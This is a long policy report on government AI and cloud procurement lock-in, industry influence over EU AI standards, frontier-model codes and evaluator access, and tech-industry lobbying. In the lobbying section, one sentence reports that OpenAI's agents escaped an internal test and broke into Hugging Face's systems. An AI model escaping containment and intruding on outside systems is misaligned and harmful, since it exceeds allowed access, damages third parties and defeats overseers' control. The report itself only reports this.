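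By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders, which made AI tools available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*. That figure includes people who have access but don't use the tools. GSA claims that the AI offers had saved $1.4 billion by September, when they covered about 3.5 million employees. That is $400 per employee, roughly the price of two full-price ChatGPT subscriptions. Few agencies would have bought that much at full price, so the real saving is probably much smaller.

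OpenAI now charges for usage at half its standard price, and its GSA agreement requires no minimum purchase. An agency whose usage would normally cost $2 million a year now pays $1 million, up from $1. Anthropic made a similar change in October (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Google extended its 47-cent offer instead. *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) reports that the deal also takes 20% off Google's cloud services and builds on an earlier 71% discount on its office software. These discounts give agencies that use Google's AI a reason to buy its other products.

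In *The coming AI reckoning*, procurement lawyer Garland (2026) warns that cheap AI could lock agencies in to its suppliers, as they are already locked in to Microsoft. He cites the Department of Veterans Affairs' 2025 contract for Microsoft software, which costs $930 million a year. An agency can take its documents to another AI supplier, but not a model it has tuned or the agents it has built on one company's tools. The initial offers also generally left out the programming interfaces that agencies need to send work to several companies' models. A former Air Force software chief filed formal protests calling the deals a trap, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending, dismissed them on jurisdictional grounds.

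GAO's chief scientist expects federal AI use to slow for eight to ten months as the introductory prices expire, according to ExecutiveGov's *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire*. Cutbacks would show that agencies were not very locked in after the first year. Garland's argument would apply more strongly later, once agencies have built their own procedures around a model. Some agencies have used the OneGov prices to negotiate their own contracts.

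### Europe and the Commission's deal with OpenAI

Comparable data for the EU are harder to assemble, because each member state publishes its own contracts. Computer Weekly's *Breaking the stranglehold* describes Europe as a little less dependent on American hyperscalers than Britain, but gives no figure for public bodies. Dutch legislators have asked their government to get 30% of its cloud services from Dutch or European providers by 2029, which suggests the present share is lower. OVHcloud, a leading French provider, had revenue of about €1 billion in 2025, while AWS had $128 billion. Neither figure measures government purchases, and some ministries still run their own data centres.

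The European Commission depends on Microsoft too. In March 2024 the EU's data protection supervisor found that the Commission's use of Microsoft 365 broke data protection rules, and in July 2025 the supervisor accepted that the Commission had fixed the problems. Four months later the Commission opened its investigation of Azure, so using Microsoft's office software evidently did not stop it from investigating the company's cloud business.

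In 2026 the Commission also arranged access to an OpenAI frontier model to find vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. An opinion article in The Jakarta Post objects that this shows an American defence contractor the weak points in Europe's hospitals, power grids and transport systems, and that American authorities could then demand this information under the CLOUD Act.

The objection depends on terms the article does not give: where the model runs, who keeps the results and whether OpenAI can read them. If the Commission stores the results itself and OpenAI keeps no copy, there may be no map for an American court to demand. Doing without the model also carries a risk. The article cites an IBM report that attacks on public-facing applications rose 44% in a year, and attackers will use whatever AI they can get. Either way, the Commission now relies on OpenAI for help with security while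 enforcing the Digital Services Act against it.

### How a public body gets locked in

Lock-in usually builds through decisions that make sense at the time. A department's developers save work by using a database that only one cloud offers, but they must then rewrite their programs to run them elsewhere. The department connects hundreds of applications to one identity system, which checks who is logging in and what they may see. Staff skills and security approvals tie the department further to one supplier, though American agencies can share security evidence through FedRAMP, which makes a new approval easier.

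Pricing also makes it harder for customers to switch providers. Besides charging for moving data out, providers offer discounts to customers who commit to a minimum spend. A customer that splits its spending between two clouds may lose the discount on both. Free offers can have the same effect. After cyberattacks in the early 2020s, the Biden administration asked technology companies for help and received "free" security upgrades. Dudley presents this as a warning about today's AI offers, because an agency that has built its defences around a product cannot easily drop it when the provider starts charging.

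British purchasing rules have made it easy to stay with a supplier. Public bodies can buy from a catalogue called G-Cloud without holding a competition. *Appendix K* of the CMA's cloud inquiry reports that existing cloud customers may have avoided competitions because of the cost of transferring data and rebuilding systems. A newer framework requires suppliers to compete, but departments generally still preferred G-Cloud. Three AWS contracts worth £894 million, with the tax authority, the Home Office and the Department for Work and Pensions, also went through G-Cloud. Computer Weekly describes them as apparent renewals, each significantly larger than the last.

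The government has also negotiated standard terms with six suppliers: AWS, Microsoft, Google, Oracle, IBM and Hewlett Packard Enterprise. The terms give small departments bigger discounts than they could get alone, but competitors complain that the terms steer money towards the six suppliers.

In this illustrative budget, an agency pays £10 million a year for cloud services it could get elsewhere for £8 million. It has 2 million gigabytes of data and 75 applications, 15 of which use its current supplier's own databases.

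| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Data-transfer charges | 2 million GB at £0.06 | £0.12 million |
| Moving ordinary applications | 60 at £40,000 | £2.40 million |
| Rewriting applications that use proprietary databases | 15 at £300,000 | £4.50 million |
| Replacing the identity system | 8,000 users at £150 | £1.20 million |
| Retraining engineers | 50 at £12,000 | £0.60 million |
| New security approval | Fixed sum | £0.80 million |
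| Paying for both clouds | Six months at £8 million a year | £4.00 million |
| Spending promised to the old supplier but not used | Fixed sum | £3.00 million |
| Total | | £16.62 million |

The agency would save £2 million a year, so it would need more than eight years to recover the cost. Under a five-year contract, the old supplier could charge about £3.3 million a year more than its competitor before switching would save the agency money. Data-transfer charges, which attract much of the political attention, make up less than 1% of the total. The EU's Data Act bans switching charges from January 2027, but the ban would make almost no difference in this example.

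Timing and bargaining matter more. If the agency waits until its spending commitment ends, it saves £3 million. If the new supplier also provides the first six months free, the cost falls to £9.62 million, which the agency recovers in just under five years. Suppliers that want a large government customer have a reason to make such offers.

### Does high spending mean dependence?

High spending, like a low rate of switching, may only mean that customers are satisfied or have moved more services to the cloud. The Home Office plans a new AWS contract worth about £1.06 billion for up to four years, compared with about £450 million for three years in 2023, according to IT Pro's *AWS cloud contract could cost Home Office over £1 billion*. The yearly cost would rise from about £150 million to £264 million. The department may be paying more because it can't easily switch, and one member of the House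 of Lords had already said that AWS was holding it "to ransom". However, the new figure includes sales tax and backup services, and the department may need more computing. The price of the same service before and after renewal would be better evidence of whether the department is locked in.

Spending figures also don't show which services would be hardest to lose. IT Pro cites a count of British cloud contracts in which AWS has £1.22 billion of the £1.64 billion total and Microsoft has £355 million. But when Computer Weekly's *Data dive* traced the public internet records of 29 departments and councils, it found that Microsoft had 466 connections to their systems, Google had 264 and AWS had 137. Microsoft often handled identity and traffic routing. Another 1,894 connections led to infrastructure that the public bodies ran themselves or hosted locally, but staff may be unable to reach those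 machines if the login system fails.

The survey counts connections but doesn't measure how important each one is, and it doesn't cover activity inside the networks. Its results are still consistent with the migration budget. An agency can move a website or a storage archive one piece at a time, but replacing an identity system affects every employee and application at once. Office software is also hard to replace because staff exchange documents with other departments that have not switched. A government could therefore have real leverage over AWS, which it pays more, but little over Microsoft.

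Multi-supplier contracts preserve some of that leverage. DVIDS's *Department of the Navy Announces Cloud Computing Task Orders* reports that the US Navy placed JWCC orders with all four companies in June 2026. The Navy can therefore give new work to whichever company offers the best terms. Having several suppliers helps less with work already under way, because a system built for Azure can't automatically move to Google's cloud if Azure fails. To have a working backup, the Navy would have to build and test the same system on both.

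British government departments now buy most cloud services separately. A programme announced in December 2026 would pool their spending from late 2027, which the government hopes will give it more leverage over suppliers. Pooling should win better prices, but it would reduce dependence only if the government divided the work among suppliers and kept moving some of it between them. For most departments, nobody has published how many days it would take to switch suppliers. A minister deciding whether to regulate AWS or Microsoft would therefore have to guess how long public services would be disrupted if the company withdrew.

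## Studies of who writes AI standards

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess benefit claims, to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Legislators left the practical meaning of that to technical standards. Many of the people who write those standards work for technology companies or consultancies. Researchers have counted and interviewed them, but have not shown that any company got its own wording into a European AI standard. In the best-documented case, technology companies pushed unsuccessfully for a text that a Microsoft employee had edited.

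### From request to legal effect

A harmonised standard goes through five steps:

1. The European Commission sends a request to one or more of Europe's three recognised standards bodies. In May 2023 it asked two of them, CEN and CENELEC, for AI standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity.
2. JTC 21, a joint committee that the two bodies set up in 2021, divides the work among working groups. Experts usually join through a national standards body, such as DIN in Germany, and an editor compiles their proposals and comments. The groups work by consensus, which members describe as roughly two-thirds support and no sustained, reasoned opposition.
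3. The national bodies invite public comments on the finished draft and then vote on it. EU-funded groups for consumers, workers, small firms and the environment can help with the drafting but have no vote.
4. The Commission checks the text against the law and its own request.
5. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a company following the standard complies with the parts of the law it covers.

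The European Parliament or a member state can object to a standard after publication, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference to it. A company may ignore the standard and prove that it complies another way, but few will want the extra work and legal risk. Most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance, so the standard may be the only detailed test applied to their product.

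The European Commission used to hire consultants to check draft standards. For AI standards it relies on its own staff. This avoids a conflict of interest, because EY, a consultancy that had done such checks, also has people on JTC 21, the committee drafting the standards. In February 2026 the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven of its officials follow the committee as observers. A year earlier, about a dozen officials had reviewed every draft. Under their checklist, tests must be reproducible, wording must leave no room for arbitrary choices, and requirements must apply to the product rather than the company's skills. The Commission can reject a standard but cannot rewrite its technical content.

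### What counts as "appropriate" accuracy

The choice of measure can decide whether a product passes. In a hypothetical example, a welfare office wants to use AI to find fraud among 10,000 claimants, 200 of whom are cheating. System A flags nobody. System B flags 180 of the cheats and 490 honest people. It wrongly flags 180 of the 1,800 honest claimants who belong to a minority and 310 of the other 8,000.

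| Possible requirement | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| At least 95% of decisions are correct | 98%: pass | 94.9%: fail |
| The system finds at least 80% of fraud | 0%: fail | 90%: pass |
| It wrongly flags at most 5% of honest claimants | 0%: pass | 5%: pass |
| It wrongly flags at most 5% of either group | 0%: pass | 10% of the minority: fail |

System A is useless, yet it meets three of the four requirements. System B would pass the first requirement if the threshold were 94%, and would fail the third if the threshold were 4%. Each row is a defensible reading of the law, but the last row protects the minority much better than the third, so a committee that picks one is making a decision about discrimination as well as engineering.

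A committee can also leave the number out. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, a company sets its own performance requirements, documents them and shows that it has met them. One expert interviewed for *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (Gornet, 2025) defends this approach because fixed technical details go out of date. Critics reply that it leaves too much to the company. In the example, a welfare office's supplier could set a target of 90% correct decisions and sell either system.

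A single number would be hard to defend, however, for a standard that covers medical devices, recruitment and border control. Gornet therefore proposes more standards for particular uses. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, doubts that either the law or the standards will answer the political questions behind such phrases. The only AI Act standard in force, EN 18286, concerns a company's quality management, so the dispute over accuracy is still open.

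### Counting the committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. For *Bias baked in*, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, searched LinkedIn and other public pages for people who claimed to be members, or whose colleagues claimed they were. Gornet joined one of JTC 21's working groups, obtained the membership list and looked up each person's employer. The committee's task group on inclusiveness sent members a questionnaire in March 2025, and the Commission cited the results in its reply to the Ombudsman.

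| Count | People covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate Europe Observatory | 143 people linked to JTC 21 | 55% from companies or consultancies, 16% from academia and think tanks, 9% from civil society |
| Gornet | 218 registered members of one working group | About 75% private, including almost a third from multinational companies |
| Inclusiveness task group | Experts who answered the questionnaire | More than half from civil society, public authorities and academia, or "independents" |

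The counts disagree partly because they use different categories. Gornet counts everyone outside government and universities as private, including consumer groups, trade unions and standards-body staff. The questionnaire's "independents" could include consultants with corporate clients, and the Commission did not say how many members had answered. LinkedIn searches probably miss people who don't advertise their committee work and overcount consultants, who have a commercial reason to advertise theirs.

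The European Commission had already acknowledged that industry had a majority, calling this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025). It added that more than 200 experts had registered, so Corporate Europe Observatory had found at most about 70% of them. In the national committees that decide how each country votes, corporate interests accounted for 56% of the experts in France, 50% in Britain and 58% in the Netherlands, according to the group's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025).

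Most of the 143 people represented industry, but few worked for the large technology firms. Corporate Europe Observatory found four current Microsoft employees, two from Amazon and at least one from Google, together about 5% of the total. IBM also had four. More than half of the corporate representatives came from European companies, though most of these companies sent only one person.

### Influence beyond the numbers

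Counting committee members gives the same weight to someone who reads the minutes and someone who writes the draft. An official on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 of its people keep up with the work and at most five write. A company with one of those five writers could have more influence than a dozen universities that only follow the discussion.

Large companies can also join several national bodies, because they have offices in several countries. One of Gornet's interviewees presented a proposal and saw seven people from different countries object within ten seconds. All seven worked for the same company and had the same team leader. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory a nearly identical story, quite possibly about the same meeting, so the two accounts may not be independent. Two more of Gornet's interviewees had seen similar behaviour.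 Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the consumer organisation BEUC, also described employees of one company defending each other's comments from different national delegations.

Microsoft employees have regularly headed the German, British and Irish delegations. The rules require a head of delegation to present the position the national committee has agreed, so Microsoft does not gain three votes, but its employees have a chance to shape that position beforehand and to improvise when the discussion takes an unexpected turn. Microsoft also hosted a meeting of the whole committee in Dublin in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored one in Turin that November.

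Gornet interviewed 16 committee members between April and October 2024, including people from large technology companies, small firms, universities, public authorities and consumer groups. Several described companies trying to prevent a standard altogether, or arguing over single words until other experts gave up. Others said that companies removed key terms from drafts or opposed numerical measures by arguing that the science was immature. An AI company may have little to lose from delay because it can often sell its system without a common standard, unlike a telephone company, whose phones must be able to call other companies' phones.

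Sixteen interviews can show that people use such tactics, but not how often the tactics succeed. Many of the accusations came from the companies' opponents in the same meetings. Alliances also shift, and small firms, academics and consumer groups told Gornet that they form their own blocs. The science of measuring AI is immature in places, so an engineer who objects to a metric may be right.

### The text that Microsoft's employee edited

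An agreement between CEN and its international counterpart, ISO, gives priority to international work where it meets European needs. Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than a third of the standards under development in JTC 21 closely resembled texts from ISO and its sister body, IEC. Of seven such international texts with a named editor, six had an editor from a company, including two from Microsoft and one from IBM. Consumer groups and trade unions with a seat in JTC 21 have no automatic right to join the international committee.

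A Microsoft employee edited ISO/IEC 42001 and also became the editor for quality management in JTC 21. According to an expert who worked on both committees, American technology companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt the international text. Other members objected that it dealt with a company's procedures, while the AI Act regulates products. They also feared that its ISO definition of risk would allow a company to weigh people's rights against its own profits.

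The Commission agreed with the critics and ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 could not satisfy the Act's requirements for quality management. JTC 21 went through the text line by line and replaced the parts that did not fit, producing EN 18286. Someone from Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, led the working group responsible. A consumer organisation, ANEC, contributed from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*.

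This case counts against simple regulatory capture, since the companies had the editor and an existing text and still lost on the main point. But the dispute delayed work on the standard by more than a year. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that companies wanted such delays, though they offered no documents to prove it. EN 18286 came out after both studies, so neither could compare it with the text the companies had wanted.

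Gornet gives one example of a definition that may have favoured companies. An interviewee complained that European standards must follow ISO's definition of transparency, which covers an AI system's outputs but not the system itself. That would suit a developer that does not want outsiders to inspect its model, but the interviewee did not trace the definition to any company's draft.

To trace a clause to a company, a researcher would need successive drafts, the comments on each and each commenter's employer. CEN and CENELEC keep their working documents internal, and their code of conduct includes a rule against revealing other participants' identity or affiliation. Even Commission officials with access to the committee's online platform see only which national body appointed each expert.

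Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about this secrecy in July 2025. The Commission replied that the court ruling giving the public access to finished harmonised standards does not cover drafts and minutes, because they are not yet law. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, found no maladministration. It concluded that the Commission had taken real steps to supervise the process and would review the substance of each standard, but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness. The decision assesses the Commission's conduct and does not settle how much influence companies have.

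### Should companies write the standards?

Companies know how their systems work and which tests are practical, and they will have to apply the finished standards. They can also pay people to take part in standards work, which is otherwise unpaid and takes years. The Commission argues that applying its expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules to JTC 21 would exclude every company that makes AI systems. One of Gornet's interviewees warned that overly precise but badly chosen requirements could kill the industry.

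Speed is a weaker argument for industry authorship. Companies can assign full-time staff, and adopting international texts would have saved time, but JTC 21 missed its deadlines despite having many corporate members. The causes may include obstruction, fast-changing technology and software experts' unfamiliarity with EU product law. New members who wanted to renegotiate international texts from scratch probably also slowed the work.

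Companies also disagree among themselves. Small firms often want specific instructions because they cannot afford lawyers to interpret vague ones. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI, including the model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing, about how they were dealing with the planned standards. Their study, *European AI Standards*, pays particular attention to start-ups and small firms, and is better evidence of how standards affect the companies that must follow them than of who shaped the drafts.

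One remedy is to pay more people from outside industry to take part. On average, the EU gives ANEC €1.37 million a year and the European Trade Union Confederation €366,000 for all their work on standards. If one expert costs €100,000 a year, the trade unions' grant would pay for fewer than four people to cover everything from machinery to AI. Money would not solve every problem, since one non-profit expert waited nine months for access to the committee's documents.

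The Commission could also write the rules itself as "common specifications", which carry the same presumption of compliance. Karen Yeung and Patricia Shaw propose this for politically disputed subjects, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. They would leave interoperability and basic health and safety to the standards bodies. The Commission would lead an open process wherever a provider's interests conflict with those of people its product affects.

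This would make clear who is accountable for decisions such as how many honest claimants a welfare system may accuse. The officials would still need technical advice, much of it from companies, and might face more direct lobbying. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to write common specifications, but said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Publishing each expert's employer and clients would be a smaller and cheaper change, and would at least let national delegates see when seven objections came from one company.

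### Late standards and postponed duties

CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025. They approved EN 18286 in June 2026, and its reference appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The reference appeared about three years and five months after the Commission's request. The other standards the Commission asked for were still in development in October 2026.

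The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties that the standards were meant to support. Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and policing will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Its reasons for the postponement include the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. In TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen says companies should have the standards and guidance before the duties apply.

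That is a reasonable position, especially for small companies that cannot design their own compliance tests. It also means anyone who slows a committee may give every company the law covers more time to comply. Companies also lobbied for easier rules, so legislators might have agreed to a delay even if more standards had been ready. The new dates are fixed and will not move automatically if another standard is late.

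### Codes and protocols for frontier models

These standards apply to high-risk uses of AI, while the AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for those duties, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). It relies instead on a code of practice published in July 2025. Companies that sign the code can use it to show compliance, but they do not get the legal presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard provides.

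Independent chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, drafted the code after nearly 1,000 people and organisations had asked to take part. The chairs held separate workshops with model developers, which Corporate Europe Observatory criticised for excluding other groups. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, while xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, which does not change its legal duties.

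The safety chapter deals with the most capable models. A developer must assess whether its model could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks or manipulate people on a large scale, and whether humans could lose control of it. The developer proposes the levels at which it would consider each risk unacceptable and explains them to the Commission's AI Office. As with ISO/IEC 42001, the company chooses the threshold, but here a regulator can challenge the choice. Since August 2026 the regulator has also been able to fine developers that break the underlying law. The AI Office still needs enough expertise to recognise a threshold that is too lenient.

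Many of the methods for such assessments come from the developers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum publishes reports on testing models for dangerous abilities and on setting risk thresholds, and its members share information about threats and weaknesses. Only developers can be members, so a regulator that borrows the forum's definition of good practice is judging developers by what they already do.

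In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in 2023, after consulting companies, universities and civil society. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let NIST's AI centre test new models before release. NIST can't force a company to follow its framework, but legislators can give legal benefits to companies that do. In Texas, a company that finds its own violation through an internal review can use compliance with NIST's guidance on generative AI as part of its defence.

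Some technical rules spread without government involvement. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which connects models to other software, has spread this way since November 2024. Google followed in April 2025 with Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Both companies later handed their protocols to foundations under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that manages shared software. Competitors can now help change the protocols, and no company can withdraw them on its own.

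By then the companies had made important choices. The first version of Anthropic's protocol had no standard way for a remote service to check whether a model had permission to use it, and developers added one several months later. If a regulator wants agents to keep a record of every payment or deleted file, it will have to work with protocols that thousands of programs already use. The companies that know those protocols best will have an advantage in saying what is feasible.

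### Yardsticks for the developers' own limits

In late 2026 frontier developers began discussing how to measure when their models become too capable to develop without further safeguards. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

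Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the fragment that actually came next, then over N fragments:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gives every correct fragment a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model scores lower. Anyone with access to the model's probabilities can calculate perplexity with little computation, without agreeing on which exams or tasks represent intelligence.

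Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which includes the company's perplexity figures and an offer to work together. Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. This can make a model much better at writing software or attacking networks without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

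Precision is also a problem. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the prediction error in Gundlach and colleagues' formula. By that formula, perplexity can't fall below about 5.5 however much computing is used, and lowering it from 6.0 to 5.8 takes about 20 times as much computing. A slightly easier test text could hide that 0.2 difference. A regulator could reduce the problem by keeping its own secret test texts and by testing directly for dangerous abilities.

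OpenAI and Anthropic both have a commercial interest in how the limit is defined. A limit on perplexity would constrain companies that improve their models through larger first-stage training more than those that rely on reinforcement learning. That interest doesn't make either company's argument wrong, and Kaplan's objections can be tested. But governments had not set a measure, so the companies that would have to obey the limit were the ones debating how to define it.

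Developers are also setting the terms on which outsiders may check their work. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic's announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, compares them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish. In November OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but the company can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

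These evaluators may see problems that a test of the finished product would miss, and governments had not secured comparable access for their own inspectors. But METR's access depends on an agreement that Anthropic could decline to renew, whereas the law gives bank examiners access and lets their agency order a bank to change its practices. If METR's staff found that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, they could warn the company and publish a report, but not stop the release.

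## Lobbying records, hearings and interviews

Meta has no government cloud business, yet it spends more on lobbying than any other large technology firm in both Washington and Brussels. Microsoft, which supplies much of the public sector's software, spends less than half as much in Washington. Perhaps a company that governments already rely on needs lobbyists less. Meta may also have more to fight, since juries in two American states recently found it negligent towards children who use its services, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Spending totals can't show which explanation is right, though comparing companies' requests with the laws that followed helps a little.

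### What the companies spend

Companies that lobby the US federal government report their spending every quarter. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million from July to September 2026. Apple spent a record $3.1 million in the same quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI also spent record amounts. The table's figures for Amazon, Google and Microsoft cover April to June and come from The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*.

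In the EU, companies declare their yearly lobbying budgets as ranges in a voluntary register. *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), by the German campaign group LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory, generally uses the bottom of each range.

| Firm | US federal lobbying, one quarter of 2026 | EU lobbying, declared yearly budget |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.9 million | More than €10 million |
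| Amazon | $4.4 million | €9 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $3.6 million | Up €1 million in a year |
| Apple | $3.1 million | €8 million |
| Microsoft | $2.7 million | €7 million |
| Anthropic | $2.1 million | – |
| OpenAI | $1.5 million | – |

Anthropic and OpenAI still spend fairly little on lobbying. In the first nine months of 2026 they spent about $5.6 million and $3.8 million in Washington, compared with roughly $19 million for Meta. But between April and June, Anthropic's spending more than doubled from a year earlier, and OpenAI's nearly doubled. In Brussels, the 23 largest spenders in the technology sector declare €73 million a year, 58% more than in 2020. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* gives €151 million for technology firms of all sizes.

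All these totals are rough. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts third-quarter spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia at $7.5 million, while the companies' filings total $5.8 million. Infobae attributes the gap to different accounting methods. Issue One puts Alphabet's second-quarter spending at $5.3 million, nearly 50% more than The Next Web's figure for Google. The EU register contains both overstatements and understatements. After the two campaign groups complained in 2025, registrants and officials made corrections worth €47.7 million, about 95% of which were reductions.

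The registers also leave out a great deal. American lobbying reports exclude donations to political campaign groups. Investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed one such group that opposes strict state AI laws, while Anthropic gave $20 million to another that supports AI safeguards. The EU register covers lobbying of EU institutions but not of ministers in Paris or Berlin, and since 2021 it has not required think tanks that call themselves non-commercial to declare a lobbying budget.

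Meeting records provide some of the missing information. Since December 2024, more than 1,400 European Commission officials have had to publish their meetings with lobbyists and refuse to meet unregistered lobbyists, according to Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU's ear* (2026). Members of the European Parliament must also publish their meetings but may meet unregistered lobbyists.

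Companies also don't separate lobbying to win contracts from lobbying over rules, so any influence from their role as suppliers is hard to detect. OpenAI and Anthropic listed cloud computing and defence procurement alongside copyright and cybersecurity. A lobbyist in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) describes AI as a matter of export controls, infrastructure, procurement and liability at once. The filings don't show which side a company took, as Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then lobbied on cybersecurity tests for frontier models, but the filing does not show whether it wanted stricter or looser tests.

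### The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models

The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, regulated uses of AI and barely mentioned general-purpose models. Member states and the European Parliament later proposed duties for the companies that develop them. In September 2022, OpenAI argued in a paper for EU officials, which Time magazine published the next year, that GPT-3 was not itself a high-risk system, although people could use it for high-risk purposes. Google and Microsoft wanted the strictest duties to fall on whoever applied a model to such a purpose. Under that arrangement, a hospital that used GPT to decide which patients to treat first would have had to vouch for a model that only OpenAI could fully examine.

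Governments pushed hardest. In November 2023, with negotiations almost over, France, Germany and Italy proposed that model developers follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, young companies that their governments hoped would compete with American companies. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the law should regulate applications instead of models. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was one of Mistral's advisers.

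| Who asked | Request | Text adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Do not treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default | Granted, but developers have separate duties |
| Google and Microsoft | Put the strictest duties on whoever applies a model to a high-risk use | Largely granted, though developers must document their models for those customers |
| France, Germany and Italy | Codes of conduct, with no penalties at first | Mostly refused: the duties are binding, but fines began a year after the duties did |
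| GitHub, Hugging Face and other supporters of open models | Lighter rules for open models | Granted for some documentation, but not for the most capable models |

Developers of the most capable models must also test for serious risks, report accidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Under the three governments' proposal, a developer that skipped those tests would at first have risked little more than damage to its reputation.

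Mistral's part in this is evidence against money being the main source of influence, because the company was only seven months old. It also had no government cloud to withdraw. France valued it as a possible alternative to American suppliers, so dependence on those suppliers gave a would-be competitor political influence. In February 2024, after the negotiations had ended, Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral. Some members of the European Parliament suspected that France had been speaking for an American company all along, but they produced no evidence that the investment had affected France's position.

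### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify several digital laws. That July, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had already called for a two-year pause in the AI Act for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The day before the package came out, the French and German governments asked for a one-year delay to the high-risk rules.

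The final regulation delayed those rules by 12 to 16 months, and one official reason was that the standards were late. The duties for general-purpose models had already begun on schedule in August 2025, so the companies got part of the delay they wanted for high-risk systems and no pause for models. Much of the pressure came from European manufacturers, which buy cloud services and AI from the large technology firms.

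The package also covered data protection. As proposed, it would let developers train AI on personal data on the legal ground of "legitimate interest", which does not require consent. A company with both a social network and an AI model would gain more from this than one with only a model, because it already holds the data. This advantage comes from being both a platform and a developer, and supplying a government cloud does not add to it.

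LobbyControl argues that the proposal closely matches what large technology firms and their trade associations had asked for. Companies sent 114 of the 138 people at five Commission workshops held to prepare the package, while civil society organisations sent nine. In 2024 Meta organised an open letter called "EU needs AI" in the name of European business. At least a third of the letter's supporters worked for Meta, received money from it or were close partners.

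A comparison of lobbying requests with the package should count refusals as well as matches, because a search for matches alone will find some. Meta complained that the package "falls significantly short" and asked for a pause on digital laws still in preparation. The Commission could also draw on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on competitiveness, which it had requested and which had already singled out data protection and the AI Act as burdens on European firms. Companies may have won particular clauses without causing the whole change of direction.

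### Who speaks at hearings

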